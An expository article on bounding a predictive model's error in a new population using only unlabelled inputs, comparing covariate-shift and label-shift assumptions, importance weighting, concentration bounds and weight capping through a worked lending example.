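# Certifying how a predictive model performs on a new population without labels

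## Why performance cannot be read off unlabelled data

A predictive model estimates an unknown outcome from known inputs. For example, it might use an application form to estimate whether a borrower will default, or test results to estimate whether a patient has a disease. Developers normally measure a model's accuracy on held-out cases, which have known outcomes and were not used in training. This measurement applies to later cases only if they come from the same population. Often they do not, as when a lender enters a new region or a hospital buys a model that another hospital developed. The outcomes needed to measure accuracy in the new population may take months or years to arrive. Until then, the lender or hospital has only the inputs, which statisticians call unlabelled data.

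Someone using a predictive model on a new population would like proof, in advance, that its error there stays below some limit. No amount of unlabelled data can provide that proof alone. Every proof also needs an assumption about how outcomes in the new population relate to outcomes in the old one, and the available methods differ mainly in the assumption they require.

### Risk, estimates and certificates

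The *source population* is the population from which labelled data are available. The *target population* is the one that the model will serve, and from which only inputs are available. A model's *risk* on a population is its average loss there, where the loss scores a single prediction against the true outcome. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, write the target risk as

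R_T(f) = E_T[ ℓ(f(X), Y) ],

where X stands for the inputs, Y for the outcome, f for the model, ℓ for the loss and E_T for an average over the target population. If the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, the risk is simply the error rate. The formula contains Y, and the target data do not.

An *estimate* of target risk is a best guess, with no guarantee against being too low. A *certificate* is a stronger claim, an upper limit on target risk that holds with a stated probability under stated assumptions. *No Free Delivery Service* (Nickel, 2024) defines "possible worlds" as all the rules linking inputs to outcomes that are consistent with both the data and the assumptions. On this account, validation is valid only if the assumptions imply that the gap between estimated and true risk is bounded with high probability over those worlds.

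Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, found that existing estimates of error were accurate on average across many changes of population but far too low for a sizeable fraction of them. The understatement grew with the true error, so the estimates were least dependable where a warning mattered most. Certificates can instead set a limit so high that it is true but useless, such as "error is at most 100%". This is called a *vacuous bound*, and Rosenfeld and Garg judge that the classical theoretical limits for changed populations are usually vacuous in practice.

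A lender has 2,000 past loans with known outcomes. Half went to a low-income band, where 30% defaulted, and half to a high-income band, where 10% defaulted. We assume for now that these loans fairly represent everyone who applies in the lender's home region. The lender's model predicts that everyone will repay, so the lender approves everyone, and the risk is the share of approved loans that default. The estimated risk at home is 400 out of 2,000, or 20%. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, turns this estimate into a certificate by adding √(ln(1/0.05) / (2 × 2,000)), or about 2.7 percentage points. If the loans are independent draws from the home population, the home risk is at most 22.7% with 95% confidence.

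The lender now plans to open in Region B. It has applications from there but no repayment records, and 60% of the applicants are in the low-income band. The condition attached to the 22.7% figure does not hold, because none of the 2,000 loans came from Region B.

### How populations can differ

Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues (2009), in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, use the term dataset shift for any change in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes. That joint distribution factorises in two ways,

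P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X) = P(Y) · P(X | Y),

and the two best-known kinds of shift each hold one factor still.

*Covariate shift* means that the mix of inputs, P(X), changes while the probability of each outcome given the inputs, P(Y | X), stays the same. Amos Storkey, in the opening chapter of the same book, gives the example of predicting lung cancer five years ahead from present smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke but not the risk for a person with given habits. *Label shift*, which Storkey calls prior probability shift, means that the mix of outcomes, P(Y), changes while the distribution of inputs given each outcome, P(X | Y), stays the same. In an epidemic, the usual example, more people have the disease, but those who have it show the same symptoms as before.

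In both examples, the assumption depends on whether the input causes the outcome or the outcome causes the input. Habits lead to cancer, so the chance of cancer given a person's habits stays the same when habits change. Because disease leads to symptoms, a change in prevalence does not alter the chance of each symptom given disease status. Credit does not fit either pattern cleanly. Low income makes repayment harder, which supports assuming covariate shift, but a household's hidden financial trouble may cause both a low stated income and a later default.

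In *conditional shift*, P(Y | X) changes, so applicants with identical forms default more or less often than they used to. Label shift normally changes P(Y | X) too, but in a tightly constrained way, as in Region B.

### One set of applications, two default rates

If covariate shift holds, borrowers in each income band in Region B default at that band's old rate, and only the proportions of the bands change. Region B's default rate is then 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 22%.

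If label shift holds, the calculation starts from the other factor. Of the 400 defaulters at home, 300 had low incomes, which is 75%. Of the 1,600 who repaid, 700 had low incomes, which is 43.75%. Label shift keeps both percentages fixed, so the low-income share in Region B must be a blend of them, weighted by the unknown default rate q:

0.75 q + 0.4375 (1 − q) = 0.60.

The solution is q = 0.52. More than half of the loans would default.

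| | Home region | Region B under covariate shift | Region B under label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income share of applicants | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Default rate, low-income band | 30% | 30% | 65% |
| Default rate, high-income band | 10% | 10% | 32.5% |
| Default rate overall | 20% | 22% | 52% |

The unlabelled data are identical in the last two columns, so a million more applications would make the 60% more precise but would not help to choose between 22% and 52%. Under label shift, the odds of default rise by the same factor in both bands, about 4.3. Without any assumptions, the applications are consistent with every default rate from 0% to 100%.

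Unlabelled data can sometimes refute an assumption. Under label shift, the share of low-income applicants must lie between 43.75% and 75%, so a share of 80% would rule label shift out. Region B's 60% is consistent with label shift, but this is weak evidence for it because 60% is also consistent with covariate shift. Ulichney and Coston point out that the covariate shift assumption cannot be tested directly from the observable data in their setting, which also lacks target outcomes.

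Even the right assumption may leave the answer poorly determined. Choi (2026), in *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift*, distinguishes non-identification, where different shifts produce exactly the same inputs, from weak identification, where they produce inputs that are hard to tell apart at realistic sample sizes. The lender's label-shift equation is an example of weak identification. An error of one percentage point in the low-income share moves the implied default rate by 3.2 points, so a measured share of 61% would give 55.2%. Under covariate shift, the same error moves the answer by only 0.2 points. If both income bands had defaulted at the same rate at home, income would carry no information about default, and the mix of applicants would be the same at every default rate under label shift. Choi adds that a statistical penalty can make an algorithm select one of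 several indistinguishable shifts but cannot supply the missing information.

### What must be fixed before accuracy is identifiable

A quantity is identifiable if perfect knowledge of the observable distributions, together with the assumptions made, leaves only one possible value for it. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) shows in Proposition 1 that, without further assumptions, the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is identifiable if and only if the source distribution and the target inputs determine a unique P(Y | X) in the target population. Anyone who can work out how often any given classifier errs on the target population therefore already knows enough to build the best possible classifier for it.

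The "if" half of the proof holds because anyone who knows the target's inputs and its outcome probabilities for each input can average the error of any model. For the "only if" half, suppose that two candidate versions of the target population have the same inputs but different outcome probabilities on some of them. Garg and colleagues construct a classifier that predicts 0 wherever the first candidate gives outcome 1 a higher probability than the second does, and 1 wherever it gives outcome 1 a lower probability. The classifier's error is strictly higher in the first candidate than in the second. The observable data are the same in both, so nothing computed from them can return the right error in each.

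For the lender, let the first candidate be label shift and the second covariate shift. In both bands, default is more probable under label shift than under covariate shift, so the recipe yields a model that predicts repayment for everyone, which is the model the lender uses. Its error is 52% under label shift and 22% under covariate shift, a difference of 0.6 × 0.35 + 0.4 × 0.225 = 0.30, or 30 percentage points.

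The proposition is about arbitrary classifiers, and the risk of one fixed model can sometimes be known when the outcome probabilities are not. Suppose the lender could narrow Region B down to two candidates, one with default rates of 30% in the low band and 10% in the high band, the other with 20% and 25%. A model that approves everyone errs 22% of the time in both cases, so its risk is known. A model that predicts repayment for the low band and default for the high band would err 54% of the time in the first case and 42% in the second. The proposition therefore does not rule out determining a particular model's risk by making assumptions about that model as well as the population, and methods based on a model's own confidence depend on such assumptions.

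As a corollary of the proposition, Garg and colleagues show that without assumptions on the classifier, no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. Any procedure that correctly returns 22% for the lender under covariate shift will also return 22% under label shift, because it receives the same input. They illustrate this with two overlapping bell curves, one for each class, mixed in different proportions in source and target, and state that the covariate-shift and label-shift formulas then disagree for every classifier. That claim is slightly too strong because of a sign error in the derivation. If the two classes are equally common in the source and the classifier cuts midway between the curves, both formulas give the same error rate. The corollary still holds, since it needs only one classifier on which the formulas disagree.

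A certificate can allow for this uncertainty, but its limit then has to be looser. A limit that had to hold in Region B under both covariate shift and label shift could not be lower than 52%, which is 30 points too high if the shift is in fact covariate shift. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves a result of the same form for prediction sets, which are lists of plausible labels that a classifier returns when it is unsure. The list must contain the true label at a set rate within every class. The proof constructs two target populations with the same source data and the same target inputs. In the first, a certain class occurs only among inputs that the model scores as typical of it; in the second, the class also occurs among inputs that look untypical. A label-free rule that is reliable in both populations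 has to list the class for the untypical inputs too, which is unnecessary in the first population. Returning every label is always safe, just as a limit of 100% is always true. The result applies when the shift is unrestricted, and it does not rule out guarantees under covariate shift, label shift or a cap on how far the source and target populations differ.

### Impossibility theorems for learning across populations

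An older line of work asks whether an algorithm can *learn* a good model for the target from labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs, a task known as domain adaptation. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examined three assumptions that the field commonly used to justify such learning:

- the two populations have similar inputs, by a distance that compares how often inputs fall in regions where two models of the chosen class disagree;
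- some single model in that class has low error on both populations;
- covariate shift holds.

Earlier work had shown that a model's source and target errors are close if the inputs are similar and a single model can do well on both populations. The two errors differ by at most the distance between the inputs plus the combined error of the best joint model. The 2010 paper shows that covariate shift cannot replace either assumption. Ben-David and colleagues pair covariate shift with each assumption in turn and construct populations on which every learning algorithm fails. For any algorithm and any sample size, some labelling of the target satisfies the paired assumptions but gives the learned model an error of at least 50%, with probability at least one half. The theorems cover simple model classes, such as a single cut-off on a line.

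In a simplified lending version of the construction, incomes are recorded to the dollar. Every source applicant has an odd-numbered income and repaid, while every target applicant has an even-numbered income. The two populations look almost identical in any comparison of income ranges. Covariate shift holds trivially because no income occurs in both populations, so no outcome probability can have changed. The target applicants could all repay or all default. A model's error rates in these two cases add up to 100%, so its error rate is at least 50% in one of them, and no certified upper limit on its error rate below 50% can be valid in both.

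This is consistent with the 22% that covariate shift gave for Region B, because the same inputs recur often in the lender's records. The records put each applicant in one of two bands, and each band has 1,000 known outcomes. If the application form had forty fields, hardly any two applicants would match, and we could infer almost nothing about applicants who are merely similar from the assumption that identical applicants default at identical rates. Covariate shift becomes useful only with further conditions. One is *overlap*, meaning that every kind of case in the target also occurs in the source. Overlap alone is not enough, since Ben-David and colleagues note that their examples still hold if every input missing from the source is given some very small probability there. Ulichney and Coston therefore assume a cap on how much more common any input may be in the target than in the source.

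Ben-David and colleagues also tested the natural remedy of reweighting source cases so that their inputs resemble the target's. Their two tasks share the same labelled source data and the same target inputs. Reweighting lowers the learned model's target error from 100% to zero in the first task. The second task flips the target's labels, so reweighting raises the error from zero to 100%. This second task violates covariate shift, but no one could detect the violation from the available data.

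The theorems describe worst cases, and unlabelled data still help a great deal once an assumption links the two populations. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, confirm that even under very strong assumptions the total number of cases required can grow without limit as the range of possible inputs grows. But they also describe settings in which most of those cases can be unlabelled target inputs, while the labelled source sample stays at an ordinary size.

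### What to assume instead

Researchers have proposed many assumptions linking the source and target populations, some of them variations on the standard shifts. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) applies label shift separately within demographic groups. It takes the error rates among actual positives and actual negatives from source data, estimates each group's new outcome rate from unlabelled target data, and calculates the target risk from these rates. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) allows the labels and only a few features to shift together, and proves that performance is still identifiable under that restriction.

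Most researchers take one of five broad views on what the lender in Region B should assume. Some assume that applicants with the same recorded inputs default at the same rate everywhere, so the lender can reweight its known outcomes to match the new mix of applicants. Others, more cautious, assume this only for some inputs, perhaps income but not postcode, and discard the rest. A third group doesn't specify what stays fixed, but assumes a maximum size for the shift and computes the worst risk within that limit. A fourth assumes that the model's confidence, or its disagreement with other models, still tracks its errors on unfamiliar cases. The last group argues that such assumptions can't settle the matter, and that the lender should lend to a random sample of applicants in Region B and wait for the outcomes. This still assumes that the sample represents future applicants, but the lender can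 largely ensure that by how it draws the sample.

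## First view: reweight known outcomes to match the new population

On the first view, the lender can estimate its risk in a new region by reweighting the 2,000 loan outcomes it already has. If low-income applicants are more common there than at home, each low-income loan on record should count as more than one loan, and each high-income loan as less than one. If covariate shift holds, the reweighted average is correct apart from sampling error. The method works for any model and any loss function, and does not require a theory of why borrowers default.

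### The weighting identity

The *importance weight* of an input x is its probability in the target population divided by its probability in the source population, w(x) = P_T(x) / P_S(x). To see why weighting works, write the target risk as an average over inputs:

R_T(f) = Σ_x P_T(x) · E_T[ ℓ(f(x), Y) | X = x ].

Under covariate shift, cases with the same input have the same average loss in both populations, so E_S can replace E_T inside the sum. By overlap, P_S(x) is above zero wherever P_T(x) is, so we can multiply and divide by P_S(x):

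R_T(f) = Σ_x P_S(x) · w(x) · E_S[ ℓ(f(x), Y) | X = x ] = E_S[ w(X) ℓ(f(X), Y) ].

The target risk therefore equals the source average of weight times loss, which uses no target outcomes. In Region B the weights are 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 for the low-income band and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for the high-income band, which gives the same 22% as before.

Region C differs more from the original population, with 90% of applicants in the low-income band. The weights are 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for low-income applicants and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for high-income applicants. The 300 low-income defaults on record count as 540 and the 100 high-income defaults count as 20, so the weighted default rate is 560 out of 2,000, or 28%.

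*Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) applied the identity to training by weighting each case's contribution to the fit. Shimodaira also found that if the model has the correct form, ordinary unweighted training is the best choice in large samples. Measuring risk on the new population still requires weights, even when the model is correct. A lender that knew every applicant's true default probability would err on 20% of loans at home and 28% in Region C, because Region C has more borrowers whose outcomes are hard to predict.

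*Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation* (Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller, 2007) estimates target risk by adapting cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on most of the data and tests it on the rest, so that each test loss is multiplied by its importance weight. The paper proves that when each round leaves out a single case, the result is an unbiased estimate of the target risk of a model trained on one case fewer, whatever the loss, model or learning method. In a simulated regression with 150 training points and a shifted target population, the researchers used cross-validation to choose how strongly to weight the training data. The average target error was 0.077 with the weighted version and 0.356 with the ordinary version, while the best achievable was 0.069.

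Their proof takes the weights as known. Weights are known exactly only when someone has set the sampling probabilities. For example, a researcher might look up each case's label with a chosen probability P, then weight that case by 1/P. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) bounds the error of averages built this way, using the fact that neither the size nor the variance of a weighted term exceeds 1/P. The lender would have to estimate its weights from applications, which adds error, but we assume for now that it knows the 50% and 90% shares exactly.

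### From a weighted average to a certificate

A weighted average over 2,000 loans can still fall below the true risk by luck. Hoeffding's inequality allows for this using only the range of the terms. A weighted loss in Region C lies between 0 and the largest weight, M = 1.8, so with probability at least 1 − δ,

R_T ≤ R̂_w + M √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ),

where R̂_w is the weighted sample average and n is the number of loans. The margin is 1.8 times the 2.7 points of the home certificate. If the weighted sample average equals 28%, the 95% limit is 32.9%. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, state a two-sided version that also guards against overestimates and would give 33.5%, but an upper limit needs only one side.

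Hoeffding's inequality treats every loan as if it could carry a weight of 1.8, although half of them carry 0.2. Bernstein's inequality also uses σ², the variance of the weighted loss:

R_T ≤ R̂_w + M ln(1/δ)/(3n) + √( (M ln(1/δ)/(3n))² + 2σ² ln(1/δ)/n ).

In Region C the variance is 0.5 × 1.8² × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2² × 0.1 − 0.28², or about 0.41, and the limit falls to 31.6%. The lender does not know this variance, because it depends on the unknown default rates, but the lender can bound it. No weighted loss exceeds 1.8, so the average squared weighted loss is at most 1.8 R_T, and the variance is at most 1.8 R_T − R_T². Substituting this bound for the variance and solving for the largest possible R_T gives a limit of 31.9%, only slightly higher.

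Both limits apply to a single model chosen in advance. If the lender compared 100 models on the same loans and kept the best, it would have to divide the 5% failure probability among them, and the Hoeffding margin would grow from 4.9 to 7.8 points.

How wide such limits are in general depends on the average squared weight, or second moment, E_S[w²]. Cortes and colleagues show that the weights average 1 over the source population and that, for losses between 0 and 1, σ² is at most E_S[w²] − R_T². In large samples the last term of Bernstein's inequality dominates, so the margin is at most about

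√( 2 ln(1/δ) · E_S[w²] / n ).

Weighting thus roughly divides the sample size n by E_S[w²], and n / E_S[w²] is called the *effective sample size*. For Region C, E_S[w²] = 0.5 × 1.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 1.64, so the effective sample size of the 2,000 loans is about 1,220. The lender can calculate this number without outcomes, but it is approximate because it ignores them. Defaults here are concentrated in the heavily weighted band, so the 2,000 loans give the same precision as about 980 randomly chosen Region C loans.

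A better proof could not remove this dependence, as Cortes and colleagues show by proving a lower bound. Their proof uses a model that is wrong about everyone. Its true risk is 100%, but its weighted sample average is the average weight of the sampled cases, which varies from sample to sample with variance (E_S[w²] − 1)/n. If the set of candidate models includes such a model, then with at least a small fixed probability, some model's weighted average differs from its true risk by at least √( (E_S[w²] − 1) / (4n) ).

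The margins cover only sampling error. If low-income borrowers in Region C default at more than 34%, instead of the 30% seen at home, the true risk is above the 31.6% limit. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring*, expect such conditional shifts in lending alongside covariate shift, and note that the same borrower's risk may change when the interest rate does. A lender could therefore break the covariate shift assumption by charging more in Region C. Enabe and Provasi (2026), in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift*, ran a preregistered test of a reweighting certificate and recorded one failure of validity. Across their data splits, the validity rate varied with the size of the label shift. They attribute the failure to the covariate shift assumption, not to the certificate.

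### When one weight grows or a group is missing

Region C is an easy case because the lender has 1,000 low-income loans on record. The table reduces the number of low-income loans but keeps the total at 2,000 loans, the default rates at 30% and 10%, and the weighted average at 28%.

| Low-income loans among the 2,000 | Weight of each | Effective sample size | 95% limit, Hoeffding | 95% limit, Bernstein |
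|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.8 | 1,220 | 32.9% | 31.6% |
| 200 | 9 | 247 | 52.6% | 36.9% |
| 20 | 90 | 25 | over 100% | 59.8% |

With 20 low-income loans, the estimate depends on six defaults, and one more or one fewer would change it by 4.5 points. Bernstein's inequality gives a tighter limit than Hoeffding's because large weights are rare, but a limit of about 60% would not help anyone decide whether to lend.

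If the lender has no low-income loans, overlap fails and the weight for that band would be 0.9 divided by zero. The lender can still compute an estimate from the loans it has. Each high-income loan gets a weight of 0.1 and a tenth of them defaulted, so the estimated risk is 1%. The weights average 0.1 when they should average 1, which is a warning sign. Many practitioners divide by the total weight to correct the average, but here that hides the warning sign and gives an estimate of 10%, the default rate of the high-income band. Every low-income applicant might default, so a valid upper limit on the risk cannot be below 91%.

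With continuous inputs, weights may have no maximum. In an example from Cortes and colleagues, the source and target are bell curves with the same centre, but the target is ten times as wide. The few source cases far from the centre receive very large weights. The largest weight in a sample grows almost in proportion to the sample size, so a handful of cases dominate however large the sample is. For bell curves, the second moment of the weights is finite only if the source is more than about 0.71 times as wide as the target. In their simulation, weighted learning succeeded when the source was 0.75 times as wide as the target, but at 0.3 times its error was still close to 50% after 5,000 training cases.

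A finite second moment is enough for a guarantee even when the weights have no maximum, but the general bound from Cortes and colleagues tightens more slowly, at a rate of n^(−3/8) instead of n^(−1/2). Bernstein's inequality no longer applies. Bounds of its type need higher moments of the weights, which *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) shows do not exist whenever the target bell curve is wider than the source.

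A common remedy is to cap the weights. This makes the average steadier by discounting the cases that best represent the target. If the lender with 20 low-income loans capped those loans' weights at 9, its estimate would fall from 28% to 3.7%, and a valid certificate would have to add as much as 81 percentage points to account for the missing weight. In a simulation by Cortes and colleagues, capping the largest 1% of weights made the learned model worse. They expect capping to help less when the large weights are real than when they result from estimation errors.

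### Reweighting by outcome under label shift

Label shift allows the same derivation with inputs and outcomes exchanged, which gives

R_T(f) = E_S[ v(Y) ℓ(f(X), Y) ], where v(y) = P_T(y) / P_S(y).

Overlap now requires only that every outcome found in the target also occurs in the source. The lender needs just two weights, one for default and one for repayment, however many fields the application form has. But nobody has seen the target's outcomes, so the lender cannot find P_T(y) by counting.

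In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) recover the weights from the predictions of any fixed classifier. They describe a pneumonia classifier that flags 0.1% of patients in its first months and 5% in January. The true January rate is probably above 5%, because the classifier was trained on data in which pneumonia was rare. Their correction relies on the fact that predictions depend on the outcome only through the inputs. Under label shift, the classifier therefore flags the same share of sick patients and of healthy patients as before. The overall share it flags in January is the average of these two shares, weighted by the unknown proportions of sick and healthy patients.

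In matrix form, let C be the *confusion matrix*, whose entry C_ij is the share of source cases with prediction i and outcome j, and let μ_i be the share of target cases with prediction i. Then

C v = μ, so v = C⁻¹ μ.

The classifier in this calculation need not be the model whose risk is in question, nor does it have to be accurate. For Region B, the lender can use a crude rule that flags every low-income applicant. At home, 15% of all loans were flagged defaults, 35% flagged repayments, 5% unflagged defaults and 45% unflagged repayments. In Region B the rule flags 60% of applicants, so

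0.15 v_d + 0.35 v_r = 0.60
0.05 v_d + 0.45 v_r = 0.40.

The solution is v_d = 2.6 for defaults and v_r = 0.6 for repayments. Multiplying the home default rate of 20% by 2.6 gives 52%, which matches the earlier calculation. Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their paper that epidemiologists working on screening tests had published a forerunner of this estimator in 1966.

Once the weights are available, the limits take the same form as before. *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts* (2019) proves a Bernstein bound in which the second moment of the outcome weights replaces E_S[w²]. In Region B, this second moment is 0.2 × 2.6² + 0.8 × 0.6² = 1.64, which happens to match the value for Region C under covariate shift, so the effective sample size is again about 1,220.

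Applying the method to Region C gives v_d = 7.4 and v_r = −0.6, which implies a default rate of 148%. Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero, because sampling noise can produce them for outcomes that are rare in the target. But v_r is negative here because Region C's low-income share is 90%, above the 75% maximum that label shift allows, and setting the weight to zero would hide this. For richer inputs, they suggest checking the label shift assumption more broadly by reweighting the source cases by outcome and testing whether their inputs then resemble the target's. Their experiments imposed label shift on standard image collections, so the results show how well the estimator works when the assumption is true.

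### When the confusion matrix is close to singular

A matrix without an inverse is singular. The confusion matrix is singular when the classifier's predictions have the same distribution whatever the outcome. The lender's own model, for example, predicts repayment for every defaulter and every repayer, so its predictions would be the same in Region B at any default rate.

Lipton and colleagues propose replacing yes-or-no predictions with predicted probabilities. Suppose the lender's model gives everyone a default probability of either 30% or 10%. Both are below one half, so it predicts repayment for everyone. At home those probabilities average 25% among defaulters and 18.75% among repayers. In Region B they average 22%, and solving 0.25 q + 0.1875 (1 − q) = 0.22 again gives a default rate of q = 52%. Another remedy is to merge outcomes that the classifier confuses, but this leaves nothing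 to estimate when there are only two. A pseudo-inverse can also be used, but it selects one of the many solutions without evidence that it is the true one.

A matrix that is nearly singular has an inverse, but the inverse magnifies errors. If 60% of defaulters and 55% of repayers had low incomes, an error of one percentage point in Region B's low-income share would move the implied default rate by 20 points. Lipton and colleagues prove that the squared error of the estimated weights is at most

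(K / σ_min²) · ( ‖v‖² ln(n)/n + k ln(m)/m ),

where K is a constant, k the number of outcomes, n and m the numbers of labelled and unlabelled cases, and σ_min the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix, which is zero for a singular matrix. For the rule that flags low incomes, σ_min is about 0.085. A perfect classifier would have 0.2, the share of the rarer outcome, so the bound is about 5.5 times larger for the crude rule. The theorem does not supply a certificate for a lender of this size, however. It applies only when n exceeds 80 ln(n)/σ_min², which means about 129,000 labelled loans for the crude rule and about 20,000 for a perfect classifier.

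With two outcomes the lender can build a certificate directly. Suppose it knows Region B's 60% share exactly but must estimate the low-income shares among defaulters and repayers from its 400 and 1,600 records. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to each group, with a 2.5% chance of failure in each, shows that the true shares are at least 68.2% and 40.4%. The highest default rate consistent with those limits is

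(0.60 − 0.4035) / (0.6821 − 0.4035) ≈ 70.5%.

Every default is an error for a model that approves everyone, so 70.5% is also the 95% limit on its risk. This limit is more than 18 points above the estimate of 52%, whereas the Region C limits are only 4 or 5 points above their estimates because they were calculated as if the weights were known. The effective sample size is about 1,220 in both regions because it measures only the noise that remains once the weights are known, not errors in the weights. For other models with losses between 0 and 1, these errors change the risk estimate by at most their average absolute value, which follows from an inequality that Enabe and Provasi prove for weights in general.

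If a lender cares about the amount lost on each loan instead of whether the borrower defaults, the outcome weights form a curve instead of two numbers. Recovering this curve from inputs is unstable, meaning that small errors in the data can produce large errors in the estimated curve. Liu and Guo (2026), in *Learning under Target Shift*, give what they believe are the first explicit finite-sample rates at which the estimated curve approaches the true one, provided the true curve is smooth enough.

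## What a guarantee costs when the weights must be estimated

The limits of 31.6% and 32.9% for Region C assume that the weights of 1.8 and 0.2 are known. With two income bands, the lender can estimate those weights closely by counting applications. With forty fields on the form, most combinations of answers occur once or never, so the lender needs a statistical model to estimate the weights. A certificate has to allow for the errors in that model's estimates.

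### Three ways to estimate the weights

A common method trains a classifier to tell target cases from source cases. The lender pools n_S home applications with n_T applications from the new region, ignores the outcomes, and fits a model p̂(x) of the probability that an application with inputs x came from the new region. By Bayes' rule, the odds of that event are the importance weight multiplied by n_T/n_S, so

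ŵ(x) = (n_S / n_T) · p̂(x) / (1 − p̂(x)).

If the lender pools 2,000 applications from home with 2,000 from Region C, the pool contains 1,000 low-income applications from home and 1,800 from Region C. The odds that a low-income application came from Region C are therefore 1,800 to 1,000, which gives the weight of 1.8. When weights are large, a small error in the classifier's probability changes the weight a lot. A weight of 90 corresponds to a probability of 98.9%, but a classifier that outputs 98% gives a weight of 49.

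Direct ratio fitting skips the classifier and looks for the function ŵ with the smallest average squared distance from the true weights. Nobody can compute that distance, but it expands into

E_S[(ŵ − w)²] = E_S[ŵ²] − 2 E_T[ŵ] + E_S[w²],

because averaging ŵ times w over the source population is the same as averaging ŵ over the target. The last term does not depend on ŵ, and the lender can estimate the other two from unlabelled applications. For two bands with weights a and b, it would minimise 0.5a² + 0.5b² − 2(0.9a + 0.1b), and the solution is again a = 1.8 and b = 0.2. The difficulty grows with the number of inputs. Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference under High-Dimensional Covariate Shifts via Likelihood-Ratio Regularization*, warn that estimating the ratio can be prohibitive for data such as images.

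Moment matching asks for less than the full ratio. It looks for weights that make chosen averages of the source data, such as the share of low-income applicants, equal to the target's. Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Projection Alignment*, choose, among all weightings that match, the one closest to equal weights. They measure closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The solution has a simple form. If Φ(x) lists the features to match, case i receives a weight proportional to

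exp( ξ · Φ(X_i) ),

where ξ is a vector with one number per feature, found by minimising a convex function. For the lender, Φ is 1 for a low income and 0 otherwise, and matching Region C's 90% requires exp(ξ) = 9. Each low-income loan then counts nine times as much as a high-income one, which is the ratio of 1.8 to 0.2. In practice Amoukou and colleagues sort each input into ten bins, do the same with the model's predictions, and match the share of cases in every bin.

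They tested the method on three tabular datasets, covering incomes, home-equity loans and health records. For one input at a time, they split the data in two, built the source from one part plus a tenth of the other, and used the rest as the target. This produced 292 shifts. Where the shift raised the model's error by 10.6 to 21.1 percentage points, the method's estimates were off by 0.9 points on average, compared with 2.6 for classifier weights and 11.1 for kernel mean matching. Kernel mean matching is an older method, and here it matched only the average of each input. The new method also had a lower false-alarm rate for harmful shifts, 5.6% compared with 17.1% for classifier weights, but both methods missed about a quarter of the harmful shifts.

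The researchers also raised the share of positive outcomes from 20% in the source to 50% in the target. The average miss in the most harmful group then rose to 6.4 points, and to 24.9 points for classifier weights. Weights computed from inputs cannot correct for a change in the outcome rate among cases with identical inputs, which label shift would cause in Region B.

These figures describe estimates, but Amoukou and colleagues also prove a limit on the gap between the reweighted risk and the true target risk. If the matched features can express every pattern of disagreement between two models of the chosen class, the gap is at most the lowest combined error that any single model in the class achieves on the reweighted source and the target. They add that this combined error is zero under covariate shift if the class contains the common labelling rule. This assumes that the inputs determine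 the outcome, which they do not in credit. In Region C, the best possible model errs on 28% of cases in the reweighted records and 28% in the target, so the theorem allows a gap of 56 percentage points even though the estimate is exactly right.

### What a cap on the weights does to bias and variance

The largest estimated weights have the most influence and are the least reliable, which makes capping them more appealing. But capping generally biases the estimate of target risk, as *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) warns. If the loss is never negative, this bias can only be downward, so an upper limit based on the estimate may be too low.

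Consider again the lender with very few low-income loans. Suppose its 2,000 records are random draws from a population in which 1% have low incomes, so the correct weight for low-income loans in Region C is 90. The table shows how the estimate of the true 28% risk changes with the cap.

| Cap on weights | Average estimate | Bias (points) | Standard deviation (points) | Root mean squared error (points) | Target share that the cap removes |
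|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 0 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 0% |
| 80 | 25.0% | −3.0 | 9.8 | 10.2 | 10% |
| 45 | 14.5% | −13.5 | 5.5 | 14.6 | 45% |
| 9 | 3.7% | −24.3 | 1.1 | 24.3 | 81% |

A light cap of 80 gives a slightly better estimate than no cap but a worse certificate, because the limit must allow for everyone in the removed 10% of the target defaulting. Bernstein's inequality gives a limit of 63.3% with the cap and 59.8% without it.

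Capping has a stronger case when the true weights have no maximum. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, estimate such weights in three steps. They begin with the *relative* ratio, which compares the target with a mixture of source and target:

φ(x) = w(x) / ( α w(x) + 1 − α ),

where α is the target's share of the mixture. This ratio cannot exceed 1/α, so with an even mixture a weight of 90 becomes 1.978 and an infinite weight becomes 2. The next step cuts off estimates too close to the maximum, and the last one converts what remains back into ordinary weights. The conversion brings back the sensitivity at the top of the range. An estimate of 1.968 instead of 1.978 turns the weight of 90 into 62.

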